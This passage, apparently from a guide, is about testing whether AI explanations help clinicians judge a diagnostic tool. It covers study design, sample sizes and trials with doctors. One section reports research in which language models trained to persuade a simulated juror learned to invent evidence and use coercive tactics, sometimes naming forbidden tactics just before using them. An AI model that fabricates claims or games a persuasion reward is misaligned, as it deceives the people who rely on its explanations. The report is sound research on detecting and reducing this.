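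They then built a model that used race and gender to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. Their explanations were sets of if-then rules describing the whole model. An algorithm searched for rules that matched the model's predictions while leaving out features that law students had called unacceptable, or including ones the students considered relevant. The researchers showed each of 41 law students one of four descriptions of the model and asked whether they would trust it enough to deploy it.

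| What students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and relevant criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with relevant criminal history only | 98.2% | 88% |

There were only about ten students per group, but the differences are very large, and they occurred even though the researchers had warned students that the rules described correlations, not causes. The study was about trust in a whole model, so it doesn't show how often users would follow individual recommendations. But it does show that a designer can't rule out a misleading explanation by checking that its predictions match the model's.

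A better check is to change one feature at a time. If the flu chart gives sneezing a large positive bar, removing sneezing from the record should noticeably lower the predicted probability of flu. The bail explanation would fail a similar test, because changing only a defendant's race would change some of the model's predictions but none of the explanation's.

### Rewarding persuasion

When a language model writes the explanation, it can invent facts as well as rearrange numbers. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (October 2026) show how quickly training can encourage invention. They had small language models act as prosecutors, using a fixed list of evidence from historical London trials. A larger model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutors' only substantial reward was the increase in that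 probability.

When the juror was initially skeptical, 100 training steps raised the average increase in the juror's probability of conviction from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also used over 25% more kinds of misleading or coercive tactics, such as misrepresenting the evidence or pressing the juror to change its belief. These behaviors carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which were not part of the training.

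Telling the models which tactics were unacceptable helped at first, but the effect faded during training. Some models correctly listed the forbidden tactics in their written reasoning just before using them. Teaching the models to recognize invented claims made them almost perfect at it, but they used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.

Penalizing each unacceptable tactic in the reward did reduce these tactics by 55–57%, but the models became much less persuasive. Their influence on the juror grew by 26–27% during training, compared with about 76% and 132% without the penalty, from slightly different starting points. Combining the penalty with examples of acceptable persuasion from a stronger model improved both measures.

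The same language model acted as the juror and identified the unacceptable tactics, so the figures may not apply to people. The reward also differs from Shu and colleagues', which was based on correct decisions rather than persuasion in one direction. Still, suppose a language model is trained to explain flu diagnoses and rewarded whenever the doctor decides correctly. For a training patient who has flu, inventing a fever would increase the reward. With a new patient, the model doesn't know the true diagnosis and could just as easily invent a fever to support a wrong one.

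### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct safeguard is to keep every altered attribution close to the real one, instead of checking only the total. If no bar in the flu patient's chart could move by more than 0.03, the most discouraging chart the algorithm could produce would show +0.18, +0.06 and −0.17. It would lower the predicted chance of acceptance from 76% to 72%, whereas the looser constraint allowed a drop to 34%. The tighter limit would also remove most of the method's influence, both harmful and beneficial.

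Even small changes can mislead users if they always push in the same direction. If repeated LIME runs vary by 0.03, every chart within that range describes the model about equally well. Always choosing the most persuasive chart would still steer users, even though each chart would pass a faithfulness check.

Designers can have software check every claim in a written explanation against the patient's record and penalize invented claims during training. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that this makes the explanations less persuasive, which may be acceptable for a tool that should help doctors judge its advice. The check can't catch an explanation that misleads through a true but carefully selected list of symptoms.

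Telling doctors that the tool adapts its explanations would let them take this into account. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the AI is modeling their trust, and Buçinca and colleagues argue that users should choose the system's goals and which personal information it may use. The flu tool could mark adapted explanations and keep the original chart one click away. Doctors who know that a chart adapts to them may react differently, so the designer would have to collect new behavior data. They may also start to doubt accurate explanations. None of the experiments described here compared users who knew about the adaptation with users who didn't, so the size of these effects is unknown.

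Doctors could also question the model directly, for instance by asking how its predictions differ between patients who sneeze and those who don't. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six law students explore the bail model this way, only one trusted it. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate. Exploring a model also takes time that a doctor may not have, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants never even clicked on a source.

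Records of how doctors respond to explanations need protection too, because anyone who has them can train a behavior network and choose its targets. Li and Yin needed only 42 to 80 people per task and didn't need access to the AI model. Restricting access to these records makes manipulation harder, but also makes it harder for outside researchers to check whether a tool is steering its users. A hospital could store the records itself, along with every version of an explanation its doctors saw and the target used to produce it, and give auditors access. But a manager could then use this detailed information about doctors' judgment against them.

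## Designing a test with users

Suppose the designer has rewritten the flu tool's explanation and wants to know whether doctors have become better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice. A test could have five steps:

1. Give each doctor 20 past patients with known diagnoses, including four about whom the tool is wrong.
2. Randomly assign each doctor to one of four displays: the advice alone, the advice with a confidence score, the advice with the old explanation, or the advice with the new one.
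3. Tell the doctors how often the tool is right and how their decisions will affect their pay.
4. Record whether they accept each recommendation.
5. Compare the displays using an analysis chosen before the test began.

### What to expect

On average, people do better with an AI's help than alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found this in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

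| Person with AI compared with | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If the flu tool is more accurate than the doctors, doctors using it will probably do worse than the tool alone, whatever explanation it gives. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing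 when to trust their own judgment.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in results between experiments with and without explanations, or between those with and without confidence scores. They suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both. But their analysis compares experiments that also differed in task, model and participants, and it groups good explanations with bad ones. It is a reason to plan for a small effect, but only weak evidence about any particular change to an explanation.

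### Control groups

If doctors do better with the new explanation than with the old one, that may be only because the old one was harmful, and removing it might work just as well. Comparing these doctors with the group that sees only the advice can show whether this is true.

If the new explanation also beats the advice alone, the benefit may come entirely from showing the model's confidence, and a plain percentage might work as well. The confidence group should see the same corrected probability that the new explanation uses, because a less accurate one would make the explanation look better than it is.

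A fifth group that diagnoses the patients without the tool would show whether doctors and the tool achieve complementary performance. If the designer can include only one control group, the confidence-score group is usually the best choice, since a confidence score is the simplest alternative likely to work.

### Choosing the cases

A tool that is right 80% of the time makes only four mistakes in 20 cases. If the designer picks cases so that half the advice is wrong, each doctor sees four mistakes in only eight cases. Many experiments do this, but doctors who notice so many mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be in real use. If the designer has told them that the tool is right 80% of the time, they may instead accept wrong advice that they would have questioned if they had known half the advice was wrong.

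The designer can estimate accuracy in real use by applying the measured acceptance rates to 80 right and 20 wrong recommendations. This assumes that doctors would accept the same shares of right and wrong recommendations when mistakes are rarer. Discrimination (*d′*) is more likely to stay the same than acceptance bias, which should depend on how often doctors expect mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to compare several explanations using many wrong recommendations, tell the doctors the true error rate, and then test the best explanation again at the tool's usual error rate.

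The test cases in which the tool is wrong should be a random sample of its real mistakes. If the designer picked mostly mistakes the tool made with low confidence, wording matched to the tool's confidence would seem more effective than it is.

The choice of cases can also matter more than the change the designer is testing. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of skin lesions. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that influenced the model. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five introductions and one of five sets of 15 cases. The introductions contained no examples, confident examples, unconfident examples, one of each, or one of each plus a warning showing that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could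 greatly change the prediction.

Ventura and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in each prediction. They measured calibration as the gap between these ratings and the model's performance, using six benchmarks such as its accuracy on the cases shown. On average, the set of cases explained 30.6% of the variation in this gap, and the introduction explained another 3.2%.

The gap between participants' trust ratings and the model's performance differed between sets, which Ventura and colleagues take as a sign that participants noticed how good the predictions were. But the gap would differ even if participants noticed nothing, because the model's performance would vary while their ratings stayed the same. The sets explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

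People who saw the warning trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples (73% versus 67%), and the two groups' calibration differed significantly in three of the six analyses. People who saw the warning did not differ significantly from those who saw one example of each kind without it, so the examples may have caused the differences. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. Participants never decided whether to follow the AI, so the study does not show how the warning or the examples affect reliance.

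The flu test should use the same patients for every display. Otherwise, the designer could mistake a difference between patients for an effect of the explanation. Drawing each doctor's 20 cases from a large pool also makes the result depend less on a few unusual patients.

### What participants know and earn

An experiment can show that people used information badly only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision from that information. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) applied this standard to 39 studies that reported flaws in AI-assisted decisions. Only 10 met it in at least one condition.

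In one invented example, people decide whether to book flights with help from an AI that predicts delays. Nobody tells them how often flights are late or exactly what the model's confidence score refers to. If people follow more wrong predictions when they see explanations, the effect is real, but it doesn't show that they reasoned badly, because they lacked the information to know when following the AI was the better choice.

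Hullman and colleagues also recommend using the same scoring rule to pay participants and to judge their decisions. If following wrong advice does twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, the flu test could deduct $1 from a doctor's bonus for the first error and 50 cents for the second. The designer should also count the first error as twice as bad when comparing the explanations. If the designer paid for accuracy but judged doctors by harm, doctors could be marked down for the decisions that earned them the most money.

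Many researchers give little thought to how they pay participants. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies with crowd workers. Researchers reported paying a bonus on top of base pay in 47 of them, and only a bonus in five. They seldom explained how they chose the amounts.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) points out that the usual bonus rewards correct final answers, so people earn the same whether they check the AI's advice or accept it unread. The paper tests bonuses designed to make solving every case alone as worthwhile as always following the AI. Such a bonus can itself change how much people rely on the AI, so a test of explanations should offer it to every group or to none.

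The designer also has to decide whether to reveal the right diagnosis after each case. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. When people got explanations but no feedback on the right answer, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both explanations and feedback, the pair seemed to do better than either alone, by 0.30 standard deviations, although the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

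Feedback may teach people when an explanation is a sign that the AI is right. But only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so the difference between results with and without feedback may have other causes. If doctors will not learn the true diagnosis for days in real use, immediate feedback during the test could make the new explanation look more useful than it will be. The designer could check this by giving feedback to a random half of the doctors.

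### The main test

The main test is whether the new explanation affects acceptance of wrong advice differently from acceptance of right advice, which statisticians call an interaction between the explanation and the advice's correctness. A significant drop for wrong advice and a nonsignificant drop for right advice do not show an interaction, because the two drops may be about the same size.

Comparing percentages can mislead too, because acceptance can fall by more points for wrong advice than for right advice while *d′* stays the same. The designer can avoid this problem with a probit model:

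$$\Phi^{-1}\big(P(\text{accept})\big)=\beta_0+\beta_1R+\beta_2E+\beta_3RE+u_{\text{doctor}}+v_{\text{patient}}$$

*R* is 1 when the advice is right and 0 when it is wrong. *E* is 1 for the new explanation and 0 for the control display. Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the same conversion as *z* in the formula for *d′*. *u* allows for some doctors accepting more advice than others, and *v* allows for some patients' recommendations looking especially convincing. β<sub>1</sub> is *d′* with the control display. β<sub>3</sub>, the interaction the designer wants to test, is the change in *d′* with the new explanation.

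Before collecting data, the designer should publicly register this test, the main control group, the number of doctors and the rules for excluding anyone. Four displays allow six pairwise comparisons, so three outcomes would allow 18 possible tests. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 60%. Registration lets readers see which test was planned, and the designer can still explore the data further.

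### How many participants

Suppose the designer wants to detect a fall in acceptance of wrong advice from 54% to 47%. These are roughly the rates that Palod and colleagues found for the answer alone and for two-sided explanations, with 25 people per group. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of independent judgments of wrong advice per group is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.54\times0.46+0.47\times0.53\big)}{(0.54-0.47)^2}\approx796$$

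Judgments by the same person are not independent, because some people accept more advice than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar they are. If each person judges *m* wrong recommendations, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With *m* = 4 and ρ = 0.2, this factor is 1.6:

$$\text{people per group}=\frac{796\times1.6}{4}\approx320$$

With 25 people per group, the chance of detecting the same difference would be only about 12%.

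The right value of ρ is uncertain. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), in which clinicians each judged four cases, planned for values from 0.1 to 0.4. Over that range, the flu test would need about 260 to 440 people per group. The sepsis study aimed for 250 clinicians in total, so a test as large as the flu test may be practical only with lay participants.

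Giving each person more cases helps less and less:

| Wrong cases per person | Total cases at a 20% error rate | People per group (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 796 |
| 4 | 20 | 318 |
| 10 | 50 | 223 |
| 20 | 100 | 191 |

Testing the interaction usually takes more people because the estimate for right advice is also uncertain. Suppose each person judges four right and four wrong recommendations, and acceptance of right advice stays at 70%. Detecting the change in *d′* would then take about 340 people per group if a person's judgments were similar only because of a general tendency to accept advice, and about 670 per group if people's responses to right advice were unrelated to their responses to wrong advice.

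Simulation can handle such complications better than a sample-size formula. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a model to pilot data from 57 people, replaced the estimated effects with the ones the study was meant to detect, including an interaction, and simulated experiments of different sizes. It found that 300 participants would be enough to detect them.

Showing that an explanation does no harm can take more participants than showing that it helps. The target for the flu tool was to reduce acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 25% without lowering acceptance of right advice by more than two percentage points. If each doctor sees 20 patients, about 60 doctors per group are enough to detect the drop in acceptance of wrong advice. If doctors accept 80% of right advice with either display, ruling out a drop of more than two points would take about 1,570 doctors per group.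 Allowing a drop of five points would cut this to about 250, so the designer may have to accept a looser limit.

### When a headline outruns the statistics

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied AI help with visual puzzles and with logic questions from the law school admission test in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In the paper's first version, titled *The Persuasion Paradox* (April 2026), they concluded that written explanations can make people more confident and more reliant on AI without improving their decisions, and sometimes make those decisions worse.

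The evidence for harm came from the visual puzzles. People recovered from 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw a language model's explanations and from 37.5% when they saw the probabilities the AI gave to each answer. The first version reported the differences in recovery as significant, with *H*(5) = 50.55. But it gave the same statistic for the differences in accuracy, so it seems to contain no separate test of recovery.

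The five degrees of freedom in brackets are another warning sign, because they mean that the test compared six groups, although people took part in only five. The sixth was apparently a hypothetical policy that accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was more than 10 percentage points ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Cohen and colleagues calculated the policy's results from the answers of the 20 people who saw probabilities, so it was not an independent group.

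If the explanation group also had 20 people, the recovery rates correspond to 13 and 30 of 80 mistakes. Assuming an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the difference has a p-value of about .017. Correcting for the six possible pairs among the four AI displays raises this to about .10. The difference may be real, but the evidence is much weaker than the first version made it seem.

Even a significant difference would not show that the explanations caused it. The explanation group saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probability group saw answers from another model, DCNet. The researchers chose the puzzles separately for each display so that six of the ten answers would be right. The mistakes in one set may have been easier to spot than those in the other.

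On the logic questions, people were right 72.5% of the time with the language model's explanations and 48.5% with the AI's answer alone (p < .001). The AI itself was right 60% of the time. The researchers had asked the language model for a short explanation of every answer option, which may have helped people notice when its choice was wrong. The first title therefore described one task's result better than the other's.

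The August 2026 revision is more careful. Its new title refers to "different strategies for different tasks". It reports that no display significantly outperformed the AI's answer alone on the visual puzzles, and it calls the advantage of probabilities there only descriptive. It also treats the hypothetical policy as a benchmark instead of a group of participants.

### Simulated users

Language models can simulate users, which costs far less than recruiting people. *ConSim* (2025) uses them to compare explanations at scale and to suggest which human studies are worth running, but not to replace those studies. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models reproduced the direction of effects in a human experiment, while others exaggerated or distorted their size.

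A direct test on reliance was less encouraging. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) compared simulated users with people in an earlier study, who saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. The study reported reliance rates for five subject areas and three levels of expressed certainty. The best simulated user missed these rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its error on the differences between subject areas was 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 points for assuming no differences. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with new people would give an error of about 3.5 points.

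Another model ranked the 15 rates in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.87) but was off by 30.9 points on average. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

A designer who only wants to choose between explanations may not need accurate rates. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests whether 14 models rank explanations as people did in five studies. Its theoretical analysis shows that the ranking will be correct if the simulation's errors are small compared with the real differences between explanations, or similar for each explanation. Suppose doctors would accept 54% of wrong advice with the old explanation and 47% with the new one. A simulation that overstates both rates by 20 points still ranks the explanations correctly. A simulation that understates the first rate by five points and overstates the second by five gives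 49% and 52%, which leads the designer to pick the worse explanation.

For the flu tool, simulated doctors could help the designer cut 20 draft explanations to two or three and find confusing instructions. They can't show how much real doctors' reliance would change, so the designer shouldn't use them to set the sample size or to claim that an explanation works. They are least useful for testing an explanation that was trained on the same simulator, because it may work only because of the simulator's quirks.

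## What studies with clinicians show

Most participants in the experiments so far were lay people working online. Doctors know enough medicine to notice when the reason given for a diagnosis is absurd, but they may have only a few minutes per patient, and they are responsible for the decision. Researchers have often tested the effect of expertise, but they know much less about the effects of time pressure and responsibility, because clinicians in these studies usually judge written cases in which no patient can be harmed.

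### Heatmaps from a biased model

Expertise should protect clinicians most when a model's reasons are plainly irrelevant. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the patient's acute respiratory failure.

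Participants judged two patients without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the participants also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased model, the heatmap could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows changes from this baseline in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

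| Predictions from | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the irrelevant highlights and stop relying on the model. But even with heatmaps, the biased model made clinicians much less accurate than they were without AI. The heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy (2.3 points, interval −2.7 to 7.2), which could be chance. The interval also includes a recovery of nearly two thirds, so the study doesn't show that heatmaps are useless.

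The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment did much better at spotting a model that relied on snow, but they only had to assess the model, while Jabbour and colleagues' participants had to diagnose a patient. A heatmap also shows which areas of an image influenced the model, but not how the model used them. A doctor can't tell from a bright patch over a bone that the model is using age as a shortcut.

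### Boxes and example X-rays

Radiologists might make better use of AI explanations than hospital generalists do. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, recruited 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right about six of them. Some saw local explanations, which boxed the important parts of the X-ray. Others saw global explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested diagnosis.

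| Explanation | Accuracy, right advice | Accuracy, wrong advice | Average time on right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 92.8% | 23.6% | 19.0 seconds |
| Example X-ray | 85.3% | 26.1% | 22.7 seconds |

Physicians were significantly more accurate with box explanations than with example explanations when the AI's advice was right, but the difference when the advice was wrong could easily be due to chance (p = .39). Overall, physicians shown boxes made about 76% of diagnoses correctly, and those shown examples about 71%. Accepting every AI suggestion would have resulted in 75% accuracy.

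Prinster and colleagues also found a significant interaction between the type of explanation and whether the advice was right (p = .01 after correction). But they tested accuracy instead of acceptance, so the same interaction would have appeared if boxes had only made physicians accept more advice, because accuracy would have risen with right advice and fallen with wrong advice. Rearranging their estimates gives a test of discrimination, or how well physicians told right advice from wrong. Boxes may have improved it, with a *d′* of about 0.74 compared with 0.41 for examples, but the evidence is borderline (p ≈ .06). This calculation assumes that every wrong diagnosis after wrong advice matched the advice.

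Boxes also made physicians quicker to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues call this "simple trust" and warn that it could increase overreliance. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

Expertise changed how physicians responded to the AI's stated confidence, which the researchers had assigned at random, regardless of whether the advice was right. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the stated confidence was low, while the other physicians did so only if it was high. A designer who tunes an explanation on generalists should therefore test it again on specialists.

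### Reasons that clinicians can check

Some explanations help radiologists. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions, was 83.8% with an AI that explained its predictions and 79.1% with one that didn't (p = .010). Both groups had a disease detection rate of 90.4%. If this is the share of X-rays with lesions that radiologists caught, those who saw explanations correctly cleared about 77% of the X-rays without lesions, and those who didn't cleared about 68%.

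This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability. A radiologist who knows where the AI suspects a lesion can look there and see whether it is real. But a radiologist can't use a box marking a suspected lesion to confirm that an X-ray is healthy, because there might be a lesion outside the box.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and colleagues reported that annotations on the X-rays made diagnoses more accurate among internal and emergency physicians, who were less specialized (p = .042), but radiologists showed no clear gain (p = .12). All the advice was correct, so anything that made physicians accept more of it would have looked helpful.

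*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a study in which visual annotations helped clinicians. The clinicians lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following wrong advice, which can easily happen when an AI is usually right.

The explanation that clinicians trust most may not be the one that best exposes an AI's mistakes. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compared three explanations of an AI's judgment of how far a cancer had spread. Radiologists most trusted the one closest to their own clinical reasoning, although it took more mental effort. Another let them check individual lesions, and their confidence in the AI fell when they found errors this way, which is a good sign if the goal is to calibrate trust.

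### Four explanations for a prescription

Written and numerical explanations raise similar problems. Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, had 41 medical practitioners review chemotherapy prescriptions with a mock-up of a decision-support tool. The tool recommended confirming or rejecting each prescription, and some of its recommendations were wrong. Participants saw no explanation or one of four kinds:

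- a local explanation, which gave the reasons for this recommendation
- a global explanation, which gave the model's general rules
- a counterfactual explanation, which described a change that would reverse the recommendation
- an example-based explanation, which showed a similar patient

Practitioners found the examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than the other two types of explanation, but did not consider the AI more competent when they saw them. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reports that practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but that the explanations didn't help them identify wrong ones. The same happened with many lay participants, even though these practitioners often used decision-support tools in their work.

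With 41 people and five displays, the study is too small to rank the four types of explanation by how well they help people spot mistakes. Its clearest lesson is that an explanation can be easy to understand without helping people check the advice. For example, a doctor may understand "this patient resembles one who had flu" but not know whether the resemblance matters.

### Asking physicians to judge the AI

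A designer could remind doctors to question the advice instead of changing the explanation. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 Japanese physicians. Each physician read 20 medical histories, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and had three minutes per case to suggest up to three of their own. Half of the physicians also had to say whether they believed the list contained the right diagnosis, which it did in ten of the 20 cases.

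Physicians who answered this question found the right diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others (p = .27). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 13 points worse to 4 points better. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, even though the study was small.

The physicians' answers show why the question didn't help. They believed the diagnosis was on the list in 87 of the 100 judgments where it was, and in 64 of the 100 where it wasn't. That gives a *d′* of about 0.77 and a strong bias toward acceptance. They were right 61.5% of the time, and removing the bias completely would have raised this only to about 65%, because they had too little information to tell good lists from bad ones and the question didn't add any.

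Sakamoto and colleagues also found that physicians diagnosed 54.5% of patients correctly when they had correctly judged whether the AI's list contained the right diagnosis, compared with 20.8% when they had misjudged it. The researchers suggest that well-calibrated trust contributes to accuracy. However, most of the correct judgments were about lists that did contain the right diagnosis, which physicians could then pick. The analysis adjusted for how common and typical the disease was, but not for whether the list contained it, so much of the difference may come from the AI listing the right diagnosis.

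Experience may not correct misplaced trust either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute found that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions, so a hospital can't assume that doctors will discover a tool's weaknesses by using it.

### Why trust ratings mislead

The review by Rosenbacke and colleagues shows that research on clinicians' trust reveals little about their reliance on AI. They screened 778 articles published before late March 2023 and found ten that measured how explanations affected practicing clinicians' trust. In five studies, explanations increased trust. In three, they had no significant effect, and in two, they raised or lowered trust depending on the quality of the explanation. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

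Not all five positive results come from experiments that added explanations. In the largest study in the review, which included 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use it. People who already like a system may find it easier to understand, so the study doesn't show that explanations caused the trust.

A study from 2026 shows how poorly trust ratings can reflect reliability. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, asked 275 Spanish health professionals to evaluate 16 descriptions of clinical AI systems. The descriptions varied in eight ways, including these four:

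| Feature of the described AI | Estimated effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Familiar interface | 0.71 |
| Agreement among the clinical team | 0.64 |
| Explainability | 0.63 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.10 |

Explainability had about six times the effect of stated accuracy on doctors' reported trust. By these estimates, if a hospital replaced its flu tool with a less accurate version that included a SHAP chart, doctors could report more trust in the worse tool. A familiar interface or a polished screen can also create unwarranted trust.

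The size of the accuracy effect depends on how far apart the stated accuracies were. Professionals may also have good reasons to discount an accuracy figure, for example if it comes from another hospital's patients, and a team's agreement can be evidence that a tool works. The study shows that clinicians' ratings would be a poor way to find out whether they would follow an inaccurate tool because it is explainable. It doesn't show that they would, because the participants rated descriptions and had no advice to accept or reject.

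In a survey of 41 health professionals by Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust. A cardiologist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* wanted proof that a tool "works safely in our patients and in our hospital". Such evidence may well persuade doctors more than a percentage in a vignette.

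Trust can also fall when decisions improve. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports lower trust ratings when clinicians saw how much each feature contributed (4.62) than when they saw the Centor score, a standard checklist of symptoms (4.95). Ratings were also lower when the display included the AI's performance figures (4.65). A designer choosing among these displays by trust ratings might have rejected those that gave clinicians the most information about the AI.

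Researchers still rely heavily on ratings to measure trust. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 did so mainly through self-reports. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) had three physicians judge the diagnoses and treatment plans of three models, and it treats their intention to adopt a model's output as a sign of reliance. But that intention doesn't show whether a physician would reject the output when it is wrong.

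### What the clinician studies changed

Five of the studies above most directly test whether clinicians' trust or reliance depends on explanations or on an added calibration step. None modified an explanation algorithm. Three compared existing kinds of explanation with each other or with no explanation, and the other two didn't show participants any actual explanations.

| Study | Clinicians | What the researchers varied |
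|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 | Heatmaps or none, with an ordinary and a biased model |
| Prinster and colleagues | 220 | Boxes or example X-rays, both prepared by radiologists |
| Naiseh and colleagues | 41 | Four kinds of explanation or none |
| Sakamoto and colleagues | 20 | A question about the AI's list or no question |
| Ríos-Díaz | 275 | Whether a described AI was explainable, along with seven other features |

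These studies therefore provide little evidence about whether doctors would benefit from wording matched to the model's confidence, reasons against a diagnosis, ILIV-SHAP highlights or a record of the tool's reliability on similar patients. The failure of ordinary heatmaps shows that designers can't count on medical training to make up for an uninformative explanation, but it isn't evidence that a modified explanation would fail.

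Some smaller experiments changed what clinicians saw. In one, five experts classified blood cells using a new method for explaining uncertainty. In another, Srinivasan and Thomason adapted explanations to how much doctors trusted the AI. Both results are encouraging, but neither study tested its method with doctors treating real patients.

Even the larger clinician studies had limited power. The flu tool's designer wanted to detect a drop in acceptance of wrong advice from 54% to 47%. This would take about 370 clinicians per group if each saw three wrong recommendations, and about 480 if each saw two. Jabbour and colleagues' study had about 230 clinicians per group, who each saw three wrong recommendations if all the biased predictions count as wrong. Prinster and colleagues' study had about 110 per group, who each saw two. A nonsignificant result from either study therefore doesn't rule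 out an improvement that a hospital would want.

### Time and alerts

An explanation that works in an experiment can fail in a clinic if clinicians don't read it. In *Explainable recommendation* (2021), Naiseh and colleagues watched 16 doctors and pharmacists think aloud while reviewing prescriptions. Some skipped the explanations because they took too long, seemed redundant or were too complicated. Others used them only to confirm what they already believed. In a later study with 41 practitioners, several said they would be reluctant to use the tool because some explanations took so much effort.

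When the AI's advice was right, physicians in Prinster and colleagues' study took almost four seconds longer if it was explained with an example X-ray than with boxes. For a radiologist who reads 100 X-rays a day, that would add about six minutes. The extra time may be worthwhile if it prevents mistakes, but the physicians who took longer were not clearly better at catching wrong advice.

The eight doctors who helped Naiseh and colleagues redesign their tool suggested adding friction, such as making users confirm a decision before it takes effect. Friction might make doctors read an explanation they would otherwise skip, but if every patient's record requires the same extra click, they may learn to click without reading. It makes more sense to reserve friction for recommendations that are likely to be wrong, based on past data.

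Warnings have a similar problem, which gets worse as the tool improves. Suppose the flu tool shows a warning with 70% of its wrong recommendations and 30% of its right ones.

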